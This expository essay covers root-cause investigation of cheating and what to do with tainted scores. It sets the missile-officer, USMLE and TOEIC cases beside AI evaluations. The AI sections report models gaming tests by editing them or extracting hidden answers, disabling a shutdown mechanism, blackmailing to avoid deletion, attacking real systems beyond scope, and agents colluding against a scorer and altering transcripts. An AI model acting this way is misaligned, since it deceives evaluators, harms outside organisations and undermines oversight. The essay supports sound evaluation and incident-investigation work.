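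A condition can strongly affect how many people cheat without determining what any individual does. If, hypothetically, pressure raised the proportion who cheat from 5 to 15 percent, 85 percent would still behave honestly, but removing the pressure would prevent two-thirds of the cheating. Neither inquiry could estimate the real effect, because neither had a comparable group with the same access to answers but less pressure. The teachers in Atlanta also blamed their targets, but people who have cheated have an obvious motive to give that explanation. It is more credible when honest colleagues describe the same pressure, as missile officers did at all three bases.

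#### Excusing individuals

At the March briefing, a reporter told Wilson that the talk of a perfection culture sounded "almost like an excuse". The independent reviewers said that the pressure did not justify cheating and that the sailors and airmen had made the wrong choice. A root-cause review can explain why a group had so much cheating without determining what each member deserves. The Air Force abolished the scores and also disciplined the officers. By February 2015, 16 of them had lost pay and been reprimanded, and most of the others had received lesser penalties.

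The commanders were harder to judge fairly. The Air Force removed nine of them for failing to supervise their crews, but it also blamed the problem on leaders who controlled their crews too closely. Wilson answered that a commander should know what is going on in a squadron without directing every action. This distinction is sensible, but some of the nine had probably inherited both the testing system and the cheating from their predecessors.

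## Root causes when an AI system cheats

An evaluator can test a suspected cause of cheating in an AI model by giving the model the same task hundreds of times, changing one condition and counting how often it cheats. The US Air Force could not do this with its missile officers, because it could not go back to 2011, abolish their test scores and see whether they still shared answers.

### Four explanations and how to test them

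The model may have misunderstood the rules, as some models perhaps did on CAISI's tasks, where the instructions were unclear. The task may have been broken, with no honest solution. The test environment may have had a flaw that made cheating easy, such as a readable answer file. Or training may have given the model a tendency to cheat. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which software rewards the model for successful attempts. If the software also rewards attempts that passed by tricking the scorer, the model can learn to trick scorers.

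One incident can have several of these causes. For example, a model might take shortcuts only when a task has no honest solution and the model can read the answer file, so removing either condition would have prevented the cheating. An evaluator can often correct a rule or a task in an afternoon, but a model's disposition to take shortcuts remains when it is used in other tests and in customers' work.

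Suppose an evaluator asks an agent to repair a program and make its tests pass. One test contains a mistake, so no correct program can pass it, and the agent sometimes edits the test. The evaluator runs the original task and four altered versions 200 times each. The numbers are invented.

| Version of the task | Runs with attempted cheating | Runs with successful cheating |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original | 60 (30%) | 54 (27%) |
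| New rule against editing tests | 44 (22%) | 40 (20%) |
| Faulty test corrected | 16 (8%) | 14 (7%) |
| Test files locked | 58 (29%) | 0 |
| New rule and corrected test | 2 (1%) | 2 (1%) |

Correcting the test cuts attempted cheating by 22 percentage points, almost six standard errors, so the broken task was a root cause. The new rule alone cuts it by eight points, less than two standard errors, which could be chance. But with the test corrected, adding the rule lowers the rate from 8 percent to 1 percent. An evaluator who had tried the rule only on the broken task might have dismissed it.

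Locking the files protects the score by stopping the cheating from succeeding, but the agent still tries to cheat about as often as before.

These reruns all use the same model, so they don't test whether its training caused the cheating. Giving the original task to other models, as in the grid described earlier, can show whether this one is unusual. Finding out what in its training made it unusual would require training another copy without the suspected rewards, which is expensive and normally possible only for the developer.

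A rerun can mislead if the change affects more than the evaluator intended. Adding a rule against editing tests, for example, may also make the model suspect that somebody is checking, and correcting a faulty test so that the task can be solved may also make the task easier. Some incidents are hard to repeat even with complete records, because the agent may have used a live website that has since changed. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* (2026), a post by AI safety researchers, suggests that another AI model could simulate the website's missing replies. The rerun would then be less realistic, which matters if the model behaves differently when it notices that something is fake.

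### Alarming acts with ordinary causes

The same researchers use the term "model forensics" for finding out why a model did something alarming. They call a harmful act misalignment if the model knew it went against the user's intent, and a mistake if the model didn't realise it was causing harm. They list ten cases where further investigation suggested a more ordinary explanation than the obvious one.

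In one case, models working on mathematics problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, even though their instructions forbade it. This looked like self-preservation, and it disappeared once the experimenters made clear that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the problems. In another case, Gemini 3 Pro had instructions to use only one tool, and it disobeyed when that tool was corrupted. It stopped disobeying once the experimenters told it what to do if the tool failed.

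Sometimes a change in the instructions removes only part of the behaviour. In an experiment where Claude Opus 4.1 faced deletion, it blackmailed people in 86 percent of runs. When the experimenters removed an instruction to consider what its situation meant for its ability to pursue its goals, the rate fell to 18 percent. The instruction explains most of the blackmail, but the blackmail that remained must have another cause.

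The researchers chose their ten cases to make a point, so the list doesn't show how often alarming acts have ordinary causes. Also, an act that stops after a clarification may not have been innocent. An employee who takes home office stationery until the boss forbids it may have known that the boss would object. Similarly, a model disposed to exploit every gap in its instructions would stop when somebody closed the gap.

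An evaluator can check whether a model misunderstood its task by asking it, outside the task, what the instructions require. The researchers did this with Kimi K2 Thinking, which had to add an automatic error check to a software project and save the change. The project already contained many errors, and the check blocked the save until the model fixed them. In 13 percent of runs, the model bypassed the check instead. When the researchers described the situation in the third person, it never recommended leaving the errors, so it had probably not misunderstood the job. It also bypassed the check less often when there were fewer errors to fix, which fits an aversion to long, tedious work.

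The researchers concluded that the cause was laziness. They found no substantial evidence that the model knew the developer would disapprove, because it didn't steer a reviewer away from its shortcut when it had the chance, though they acknowledge that it may have recognised the test. A model that can state what the user wants and then does something else arguably already comes close to their definition of misalignment.

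### Tasks with no honest solution

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) broke tasks on purpose, as Ghosh later did in the study of whether models disclose their cheating. They took 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 shorter programming problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark, then changed the tests to contradict the written description of what the program should do. They made two versions of each task, one with a single expected answer altered and one with an added test that contradicted an existing one. They told the models to follow the description, so they counted any pass as cheating.

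GPT-5 cheated on 76 percent of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered answer and 54 percent of those with contradictory tests. It cheated on only 2.9 percent of the shorter problems with one altered answer. The researchers measured these rates after searching for instructions that would keep cheating low.

The table shows how two changes affected cheating on tasks with contradictory tests.

| Change | Tasks | Model | Before | After |
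|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Stricter instructions | LiveCodeBench | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | LiveCodeBench | o3 | over 85% | 33% |
| Stricter instructions | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter instructions | SWE-bench | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Option to stop | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop | SWE-bench | o3 | 49% | 12% |

The loosest instructions told the model to follow the description and pass all the tests, though it could not do both. Even without the demand to pass, GPT-5 and o3 cheated on more than 85 percent of the LiveCodeBench problems. The strictest version told the model to stop and explain if a test was wrong, and not to shape its code to pass. Every version forbade editing the tests, so a model that edited one broke an explicit rule.

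The option to stop let a model end the run by asking for a person to intervene. On the SWE-bench tasks, it reduced cheating much more than stricter wording did, at least for OpenAI's models. Much of their cheating apparently depended on having no accepted way to give up. The option had far less effect on Claude Opus 4.1, so an evaluator who had tested only GPT-5 would have overestimated how well it works in general.

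The models also cheated in different ways. On the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79 percent of their cheating runs. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods, such as adding a special case for the test. Making the test files read-only was therefore particularly effective against Opus 4.1 but left other methods open. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating almost to zero, but it also lowered the models' scores on the original tasks, which had no contradictory tests.

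Because the models faced the same tasks, these differences suggest that training matters as well as the task. More capable models generally cheated more, but Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older and weaker Claude Sonnet 3.7, so ability doesn't explain all the differences. Difficulty isn't a good explanation either, since models cheated more on the impossible versions of originally easy tasks.

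Every task in ImpossibleBench is impossible, so its results don't show how often the models cheat on ordinary work. A few passes may also have come from honest misreadings. Opus 4.1 once kept an outdated setting that the altered test required and justified this as "backward compatibility". Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether it had misunderstood the task.

The models in these experiments are now old, and newer ones may behave better. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) reports on Siren, a set of tests in which Anthropic gave six Claude models routine tasks in deliberately weakened environments. Claude Mythos 5 misused resources outside its permitted area in 25.8 percent of scenarios and Mythos 5.1 in 12.7 percent. For Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models, the rates were between 0.6 and 1.6 percent. Stating the rules reduced attempts to go outside the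 permitted area, so the instructions mattered as well as the model. Anthropic was testing its own products, and the rates don't estimate how often this happens in everyday use.

### When clearer evidence changes little

A company can be too quick to accept an ordinary explanation, such as a configuration error. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during hacking tests. The test environments should have had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured them. The models' reasoning repeatedly described the internet as part of a simulation, so Anthropic treated the incidents as closer to operational failures than to model misbehaviour.

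Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) withdrew that diagnosis. The company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed". Its researchers had since rerun parts of the transcripts with edited evidence.

In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. The researchers restarted the model just before it committed to this plan and added signs that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but the share in which it acted outside its test environment stayed at about 45 percent. If the main cause had been a mistaken belief that the target wasn't real, the added signs should have reduced the harmful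 actions.

The model did not upload the package by its original route when it was told outright that the system was live on the public internet, but in 22 percent of those reruns it looked for a simulated way to upload it. A reminder about which systems were in scope stopped the model 90 percent of the time if it came immediately before the model's next action, but only 40 percent of the time if the model had taken three more turns since the reminder.

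Other models responded differently. Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company whose name was similar to that of its fictional target. It was much less likely to continue when given hints that nobody had authorised the attack. An internal research model had started attacking other systems after its assigned target shut down automatically, which left it no honest way to finish. When Anthropic reran that case with an option to end the task, the model quit every time within four turns of finding the target gone. Permission to give up also made a large difference for GPT-5 in ImpossibleBench.

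These reruns started partway through a transcript, so the model may have continued partly because it could see its own earlier misconduct. The researchers also simulated the full Mythos 5 case. Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in about 80 percent of runs, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models, which again suggests the model matters as well as the misconfigured environment. Still, Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been properly isolated. Both the open connection and the model's recklessness therefore meet the definition of a root cause.

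Anthropic had less success in tracing the behaviour to training. It looked for the origin of what it calls biased reasoning, the tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, and found examples in reinforcement learning transcripts. The rate didn't rise as training went on, so the company doubts that the training rewarded them directly. Adding more training tasks meant to teach good behaviour reduced the tendency in a separate test, which is useful evidence for a remedy but doesn't show what caused the problem.

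### The inquiry into OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while taking ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents exploit known weaknesses in software. OpenAI then gave access to three outside investigators, two from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), mainly covers July 7 to 13.

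#### How the investigators worked

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had planned only the first, which lasted two days. OpenAI invited them back to settle questions about how it had put together the data, and then again to give them a more complete set of transcripts. They ended up with about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had sent one another. OpenAI staff also answered their questions.

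To read all the transcripts on site, each investigator would have needed to finish about 72 a day, and each transcript was extremely long. The investigators gave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as "often-unreliable". Some of the relevant activity was missing from their data. The agents under investigation had altered parts of about 7 percent of the evaluated transcripts, though every alteration the investigators saw was small.

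OpenAI could redact any non-public information, but it agreed in advance that the investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work. OpenAI limited them to thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, and they paraphrased others. The investigators write that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

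#### What they found about the cause

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Many of the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had impossible tasks, because nobody could exploit the specified weakness in the way the task required. ExploitGym's developers had not intended to include impossible tasks, but it can be hard to tell in advance whether a weakness is exploitable.

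The environment was flawed because the agents shared a system for installing software, which let them notice and contact each other. About 1,200 exchanged messages, and roughly 700 took part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could make it pass them, and stealing the answers seems to have been a lesser goal.

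Wijk and colleagues found that more than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack quickly took part. Unclear rules explain little of this, because the agents' reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because it might help the group's efforts to cheat, and because they tended to help other agents.

There is a strong case that impossible tasks started much of the cheating, but it is harder to say how much they increased it. Estimating the increase would mean comparing how often agents with possible and impossible tasks tried to cheat. The analysis covered only agents that had used the message board, so it leaves out those that received an impossible task and never found the board or gave up. Rerunning the agents with solvable tasks would be a more direct test.

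Repairing the tasks would also leave a question about the models themselves. OpenAI described at least one of the models involved, an internal one, as "highly persistent". Persistence helps an agent finish long jobs, but could also make it keep going when it should stop. The inquiry did not try to establish how training had produced the behaviour or whether it was part of a wider pattern. It also excluded earlier incidents during training, a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and the company's planned remedies.

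### The access investigators need

On July 28, the day before the first visit to OpenAI, METR published its own proposals for investigating such incidents. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to ask whether particular reinforcement learning runs rewarded the behaviour, whether it emerged suddenly, and whether the developer's remedies would reliably fix the cause. To answer these questions, investigators would need to run every model involved, try to reproduce the behaviour, examine complete transcripts or test environments, and interview staff. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months and that a narrower first inquiry could establish basic facts sooner.

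The OpenAI inquiry was closer to that narrower kind. The investigators arrived quickly, just over two weeks after the attack, but critics object that the inquiry was not truly independent, because METR and Redwood need a company's goodwill for access to its next incident. The investigators partly concede this. They write that they knew a report could discourage other developers from inviting outsiders, and that this affected some judgements about drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

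Critics want AI investigators to have the kind of access accident investigators have. After an airliner crash in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board can demand records and publish its findings without the airline's permission. Giving AI investigators similar powers would require legislation, and until then outsiders have to accept a company's terms or do without the evidence.

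Two later METR reports show how much those terms can matter. In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it, but had removed nothing. In November, METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help competitors. METR could tell readers about these redactions because it had secured the right to report them.

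METR's inquiry into Anthropic's hacking incidents could go further than the one at OpenAI. The agreement, which Anthropic announced on September 9, covers transcripts from outside the incident period and allows employees to share confidential information. It runs for eight weeks, with an option to extend. Counted from the announcement, that period would have ended on November 4, but as of November 23, METR's list of publications did not include a report on the incidents. The November assessment of AI research at Anthropic is a separate project, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* points out.

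## Deciding what happens to scores, people and tests

When an investigation ends, somebody has to decide whether others can still rely on the score, whether to punish anyone, and whether the test or the organisation has to change. Each of these decisions needs different evidence.

A testing body can withdraw a score if it has good reason to doubt that the score shows the candidate's own ability. To punish the candidate, it also needs evidence that the candidate did something wrong, and normally that they knew it was wrong. To change the test, it only needs to know about a weakness, even if nobody has exploited it.

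The right decision about a score can differ from the right decision about the person who took the test. A pupil whose teacher altered the answers loses the score but deserves no penalty. A candidate who smuggles in notes on the wrong chapter may deserve punishment even if the score is accurate.

### Cancelling a score without finding anyone guilty

Testing bodies often can't find out how a suspicious score came about, because they can't search a candidate's phone or force a witness to talk. They can cancel the score as untrustworthy without finding out.

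Two groups of staff at ETS review a doubtful score. The Office of Testing Integrity investigates first, for example by comparing the candidate's answers with another candidate's, or handwriting from the test day with older documents. If it finds substantial evidence against the score, it writes to the candidate, who gets one chance to reply. A panel of staff who don't manage the test then considers the file and the reply. The panel gives little weight to character references, because they don't explain why two candidates' answers match.

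If the panel also finds substantial evidence, the candidate can usually choose between four options:

- cancel the score and take a future test free of charge
- cancel the score and get a refund
- have ETS cancel the score but send the file to a college or licensing body, which makes up its own mind
- ask an outside arbitrator to decide whether ETS has substantial evidence (only for tests taken in the United States and its territories).

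The arbitrator sees only the documents that the panel saw, so a candidate who later finds a useful witness can't add their testimony. ETS's *Scoring Policies* for Georgia's teaching exams rule out any appeal to ETS. New York's Education Law, which Counsel Stack reproduces, gives candidates firmer rights. It requires substantial evidence for a cancellation and then lets the candidate choose a full refund, a free private retest, or review by an arbitrator or a court.

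Yocket's applicant guide, *GRE Score Cancelled by ETS*, paraphrases "substantial evidence" as enough to convince a reasonable person, but less than legal proof would require. Reasonable people can disagree about a handwriting sample, so this standard leaves a lot to the panel's judgement.

### Whether the lower standard is fair

A testing body that reports a score vouches for it to people who can't check it. A hospital that hires a doctor relies on the licensing exam, and so do the doctor's patients. If the exam board had to prove cheating before it could withdraw a score, it would have to keep vouching for scores it didn't believe.

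How much doubt should be enough depends on the cost of each mistake. Suppose p is the probability that a score is invalid, C is the harm done by cancelling a valid score, and K is the harm done by leaving an invalid one in place. Cancelling has an expected cost of (1 − p)C and keeping the score has an expected cost of pK. Cancelling is therefore the better choice if

p > C / (C + K)

The case for a low standard of proof depends on how easily an honest candidate can retake the test. If the candidate can retake it next week for free, C is small. With C at 1 and K at 9, the board should cancel any score that is more than 10 percent likely to be invalid. But if the candidate loses a year of training because of the cancellation, C might also be 9, which raises the threshold to 50 percent. If C were 27, the threshold would be 75 percent.

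Critics object that cancellation often works as a punishment. When ETS cancels a score it has already reported, it tells the recipients but usually doesn't give the reason. That protects the candidate's privacy, but an admissions officer may well assume that the candidate cheated.

Honest candidates may also have no useful reply to an accusation. Someone accused over their handwriting can produce old letters, but an honest candidate whose answers match a stranger's doesn't know why they match. Arbitration helps little, because the arbitrator only reviews whether the evidence was substantial.

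A milder complaint is about the cost of retesting. TOEFL Resources' *More on score cancellations due to jagged profiles*, a critic's blog post, describes candidates whose scores on the TOEFL English test were cancelled by ETS because they did much better in some skills than in others. ETS had not alleged any impropriety, yet, according to the post, they had to pay for a second test to prove their ability. Until 2022, it says, they could choose a refund, a free retest or an appeal. The critic accepts that ETS must cancel invalid scores, but ETS has little excuse for charging candidates twice when it isn't accusing them of anything.

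The validity procedure is also tempting when misconduct seems likely but is hard to prove. Using it then is acceptable if everyone afterwards treats the candidate as having no score, rather than as having got away with misconduct. Two mass cancellations show how hard this is in practice.

### The US medical exam and candidates linked to Nepal

Doctors who want to practise in the United States usually take the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE). On January 31, 2024, USMLE (2024) announced that it had found a pattern of anomalous results associated with Nepal and was invalidating the scores of a group of examinees. The decision affected more than 800 people, though the announcement did not include a number. USMLE said that such patterns can indicate earlier unauthorised access to exam questions.

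*Policies and Procedures Regarding the Validity of Passing Level Scores* (2024) allows USMLE to cancel a pass if it has a "good faith basis" for questioning the result's validity. This standard sounds even weaker than substantial evidence, since an honest doubt might satisfy it. But USMLE claimed much stronger evidence, saying that everyone it flagged had irregularities it would expect in fewer than one in 100 million cases under normal testing conditions.

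If that figure is right, luck is not a plausible explanation. Even among a million ordinary results, the chance of finding one that unusual would be at most 1 percent. But the figure is not the probability that a candidate is innocent, and neither document explains how USMLE calculated it. A candidate who revised from a file of practice questions, unaware that some were live exam questions, could produce the same pattern. USMLE would be right to cancel that candidate's score, but not to accuse the candidate of cheating. It did treat these as separate decisions, and said it would separately notify anyone it charged with irregular behaviour.

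#### The retest and its price

Examinees could ask USMLE to reconsider its decision, appeal if that failed, and still take a retest afterwards. USMLE offered the first retest free for about three years. In June 2024, it listed retest dates between August and December that year at a limited number of test centres, with further chances in 2025 and 2026.

The terms were harsh for a procedure that found nobody guilty. Anyone who failed the retest or did nothing would lose access to the exam for three years, and a second failure would mean a permanent ban. Those who passed would get their new result on the transcript, but the old one would permanently read "Score Not Available".

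Some honest doctors could fail a retest, because someone who took Step 1 several years ago will have forgotten some of the biochemistry. Suppose an honest doctor has to retake two Steps and has an 85 percent chance of passing each. If the results are independent, the chance of passing both is about 72 percent, so more than a quarter of such doctors would face suspension. The 85 percent figure is invented, but even a much higher pass rate would leave some honest doctors suspended.

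The invalidations affected doctors before any of them could sit those retests. ECFMG, which certifies doctors who trained abroad, stopped counting the invalidated scores towards certification. NRMP, which runs the annual Match that places new doctors in hospital training, warned that this affected applicants' eligibility for the 2024 Match and might affect some who had already matched to later posts (NRMP, 2024). A doctor who passed a retest in August had still missed that spring's Match. C in the formula was large, so USMLE needed strong evidence, whatever its own rules required.

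#### The lawsuit

Affected doctors sued, arguing that the National Board of Medical Examiners had thrown out their scores because of their ethnicity and national origin. A federal court in Washington at first suspended the deadline for choosing what to do, according to the South China Morning Post's *‘Discrimination’: Nepal doctors outraged after US licensing exam invalidates their scores*. Bloomberg Law's *Nepali Test-Takers Fail in Bias Suit Against Medical Examiners* (2025) reports that Judge Christopher Cooper dismissed the case on January 27, 2025. He held that the two named doctors had given up their claims by signing release forms and had not stated a valid discrimination claim in any case.

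The Board won, but neither ground for dismissal required the judge to decide whether any particular doctor had seen the questions. The ruling therefore does little to show how accurate the statistics were.

### The English test for UK visas

In February 2014, the BBC programme *Panorama* showed organised fraud at two British centres that ran the TOEIC, an ETS English test that foreign students could use to get a visa. Stand-ins took the speaking test for candidates, and invigilators read out the answers to the multiple-choice papers. ETS then searched its recordings of speaking tests taken since 2011 for voices that appeared under more than one name.

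*Investigation into the response to cheating in English language tests* (2019), by Britain's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, reports that ETS's software flagged 58,464 of 66,471 tests, or 88 percent. Two trained listeners independently checked each match, and ETS counted 33,735 as confirmed. It then reclassified some results to fit the overall pattern at their test centre. Of the tests taken in the UK, ETS declared 33,663 invalid and 22,476 questionable, and cleared 2,222.

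The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, cancelled the visas of people with invalid results and told them to leave the country immediately. It didn't let them retake the test, because it assumed they had all used deception. People with questionable results kept their visas, but had to take another provider's test and attend an interview if they wanted to stay longer.

#### How good the voice evidence was

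The evidence of widespread fraud is strong. About 92 percent of the invalid tests had the score of a fluent speaker, compared with 28 percent of the cleared ones, as one would expect if stand-ins had taken the invalid tests. At three Manchester colleges controlled by a crime group, ETS cleared none of the 2,039 tests, and courts convicted seven people.

It is much harder to say how often ETS was wrong about an individual. ETS had never used voice recognition on the TOEIC before, ran no pilot and had no control group. The Home Office sent five officials to ETS in 2014, none of them an expert in the technology, and acted on the results for two years before commissioning an expert opinion.

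Two experts then estimated the error rate very differently. One, for the National Union of Students, thought the software might be wrong in up to 20 percent of cases and the listeners in up to 30 percent. Multiplying these gives 6 percent of the invalid results, or about 2,000 people, which matches his upper figure. The Home Office's expert started from a 2 percent error rate in a pilot on the TOEFL. Because the listeners had rejected 42 percent of the software's matches, he concluded that they were strict and the final rate was well below 1 percent, or fewer than about 340 people.

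Those rejections could also mean that the software was poor. Neither expert knew which software ETS had used or how accurate the listeners were, and neither heard many recordings. The National Audit Office thought the Home Office's expert was better informed, but still not informed enough to settle the question. It also found 100 invalid tests with scores too low for a student visa, which would be surprising if the candidates had paid fluent speakers to take the tests for them.

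The recordings' chain of custody was also a problem. The audio files lacked their original time, date and location stamps, and some had come from centres run by criminals. If a student obtained a recording and heard someone else's voice, it could mean that a stand-in had taken the test or that someone had attached the wrong file to the student's name. One student received a letter placing his test in Leicester, but his bank records showed he was in London that day. Officials told him the records proved nothing, because a stand-in could have sat the test for him.

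#### How many people were wrongly accused

By the end of March 2019, at least 11,356 people with suspect results had left the UK, 2,468 of them in enforced removals. Some will have left for other reasons. People with a TOEIC flag on their record had won 3,714 first-level appeals, 40 percent of those that judges heard.

The number of successful appeals doesn't show how many people were innocent, because most people had to appeal on human rights grounds and many may have won because they had a family in Britain. The Home Office analysed why it lost for only the first 385 cases it lost. In 17 percent of them, about 65 people, the person had proved their innocence, and in another 57 percent the cheating was not proven. The figure of 65 is a minimum, and nobody can reliably estimate the total from it because people who had already left the country often could not appeal properly.

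In 2016, the courts held that the Home Office's evidence was only just enough to require an answer from the accused, who then had to show their innocence. The Home Office conceded in 2017 that neither ETS's verdict nor the expert evidence could prove by itself that a particular claimant had cheated. A parliamentary group, the APPG on TOEIC, wrote in July 2019 that the Home Office had failed to admit "an immense injustice". But in a 2022 test case, the Upper Tribunal, which hears immigration appeals, held that the evidence was more than enough to require an answer from the accused. Unless a higher court has since overruled that decision, each accused student still has to clear their own name in 2026.

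#### What a retest could have settled

USMLE offered a retest to everyone whose score it cancelled. The Home Office offered one only to people with questionable results, against whom it had less evidence. Refusing the others makes some sense if the purpose was to punish deception. As one court pointed out, a fluent speaker might still cheat out of nerves, lack of time or contempt for the immigration system, so a good retest score wouldn't show that the first test was honest.

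The visa rules required the test to establish that students knew enough English to study, and the Home Office could have checked that within weeks through a supervised retest. It could have cancelled all the invalid scores, offered the retest, and removed only people it had individual evidence against. Some cheats with good English would have stayed. Instead, the Home Office treated an untrustworthy score as proof of lying, so it had to judge correctly whether each of tens of thousands of people had cheated, using lists it had no way to check.

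The Home Office's action against organisations was easier to justify, though it also harmed bystanders. It stopped accepting the test, suspended the licences of 96 colleges and universities to sponsor foreign students, and revoked 79 of them. Weak supervision or a pattern of fraud at a college can justify suspending or revoking its licence without proof against any student. But students who had never taken the TOEIC then had to find another college, and the Home Office wrote to 4,795 who needed help. An authority that closes an institution should first arrange places elsewhere for the honest students.

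### What to do with an AI model's score

An evaluator can easily withdraw an AI model's suspect result, but it is harder to decide what to put in its place. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks, succeeds honestly on 50, passes 20 by cheating and fails 30. The evaluator can calculate its success rate in three ways:

| Treatment of the 20 cheating runs | Calculation | Success rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Count them as failures | 50 / 100 | 50% |
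| Discard them | 50 / 80 | 62.5% |
| Count them as successes | 70 / 100 | 70% |

If the score is meant to show what the model can do honestly, each figure depends on an assumption about what would have happened without the cheating. Let q be the share of the 20 cheating runs that would have succeeded anyway, so that the honest success rate is (50 + 20q) / 100. Counting cheating as failure means assuming that q is 0, so the model could not have done any of those tasks honestly, while counting it as success means assuming that q is 1. Discarding the runs means assuming that q is 0.625, the success rate on the other 80.

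Discarding the tasks on which a model cheated inflates its score if it cheats mostly on hard tasks. Suppose a test has 50 easy tasks and 50 hard ones. The model honestly passes 45 of the easy tasks and fails five. On the hard tasks, it honestly passes five, cheats on 20 and fails 25. Discarding the 20 tasks on which it cheated leaves 50 passes out of 80, or 62.5 percent. But the model passed only one in six of the hard tasks it attempted honestly. At that rate, it would have passed about three of the 20 discarded tasks, for an overall score of about 53 percent.

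The best way to estimate q is to close the loophole and run those 20 tasks again. If the model then passes six, the estimate is 56 percent. All these figures assume that the evaluator caught every case of cheating. If some of the 50 "honest" successes were undetected cheating, even 50 percent is too high.

The right way to score cheating runs also depends on who will use the score. A customer who wants working software will sensibly count cheating as failure. A safety evaluator checking whether a model has become dangerous has to worry more about underestimating the model's abilities, and could do so by giving every cheating run a zero.

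#### METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in which this choice greatly changed the result. METR measures a model's 50 percent time horizon, the length of task the model can complete half of the time. Length here means how long the task would take a skilled person.

GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model METR had tested with its standard agent software. In some tasks, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the tests it would have to pass. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR notes that prompts and task wording can also affect how often a model cheats.

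| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, while in the example of 100 tasks the success rate rose only from 50 to 70 percent. The estimates differ more because METR is estimating the task length at which the success rate falls to half, and results on a few long tasks can change that length a lot.

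In a simplified example with invented numbers, a model never cheats on two-hour tasks and succeeds on 80 percent of them. On eight-hour tasks, it succeeds without cheating in 40 percent of runs, cheats in 40 percent and fails in 20 percent. The evaluator draws a straight line through the two success rates, plotting task length on a scale where each fourfold increase covers the same distance. If cheating counts as failure, the line falls from 80 to 40 percent and crosses 50 percent at about 5.7 hours. If the evaluator discards the cheating runs, the line falls only to 67 percent and crosses 50 percent at about 45 hours, far beyond the longest task. If cheating counts as success, the line stays at 80 percent and never crosses 50 percent.

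Discarding runs caused a worse problem in METR's case because it left no data for several informative long tasks. If the simplified example lost every eight-hour run, the evaluator would know that the model does well on two-hour tasks but have little idea how quickly its performance declines on longer ones. That is why METR's interval after discarding runs extends from less than two working days to more than five working years.

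METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. The lowest depends on the assumption that the model could not have solved any of the tasks on which it cheated. In the highest, a stolen answer counts the same as many hours of programming, and the result is well outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks. The true horizon could even be below 11.3 hours if METR missed some of the cheating.

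#### Deciding without a reliable score

METR still had to say whether the model might be dangerous. It relied on other benchmark results and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, and concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. It didn't believe the model could fully automate AI research or that it met OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. Relying on other evidence is reasonable when a score is unusable, but the other benchmark results came from OpenAI. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

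When a model cheats, its developer can retrain it or restrict its use, but punishing it would be pointless. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed and shared incidents of bad behaviour, since that suggests OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. METR would be more worried by a future model that showed much less of this behaviour, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. A developer who retrains a model after it cheats should therefore test it with methods not used in the retraining.

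### A table for the three decisions

The table gives reasonable default actions for common findings. The certainty column describes what the investigator knows, and harsher actions need more certainty. When cheating is rare, a flag can be wrong more often than right, so a flag alone justifies very little action.

| Finding | Certainty | Extent | Score | Person or model | Test or organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
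| A screening flag and nothing else | Reason to look | Unknown | Hold if unreleased; otherwise leave it | No penalty; ask for an explanation | Check a sample of similar results |
| A score nobody can trust, cause unknown | Substantial evidence | One person or a group | Cancel; offer a quick, free retest | No penalty, and no penalty for failing the retest | Replace questions that may have leaked |
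| Exposed answers, no known user | Exposure certain, use unknown | Everyone with access | Retest everyone unless records rule out use | No penalty for candidates | Write a new exam; secure the answers |
| A named person cheated | More likely than not; higher if a career is at stake | Isolated | Cancel | Discipline after a hearing | Close the route they used |
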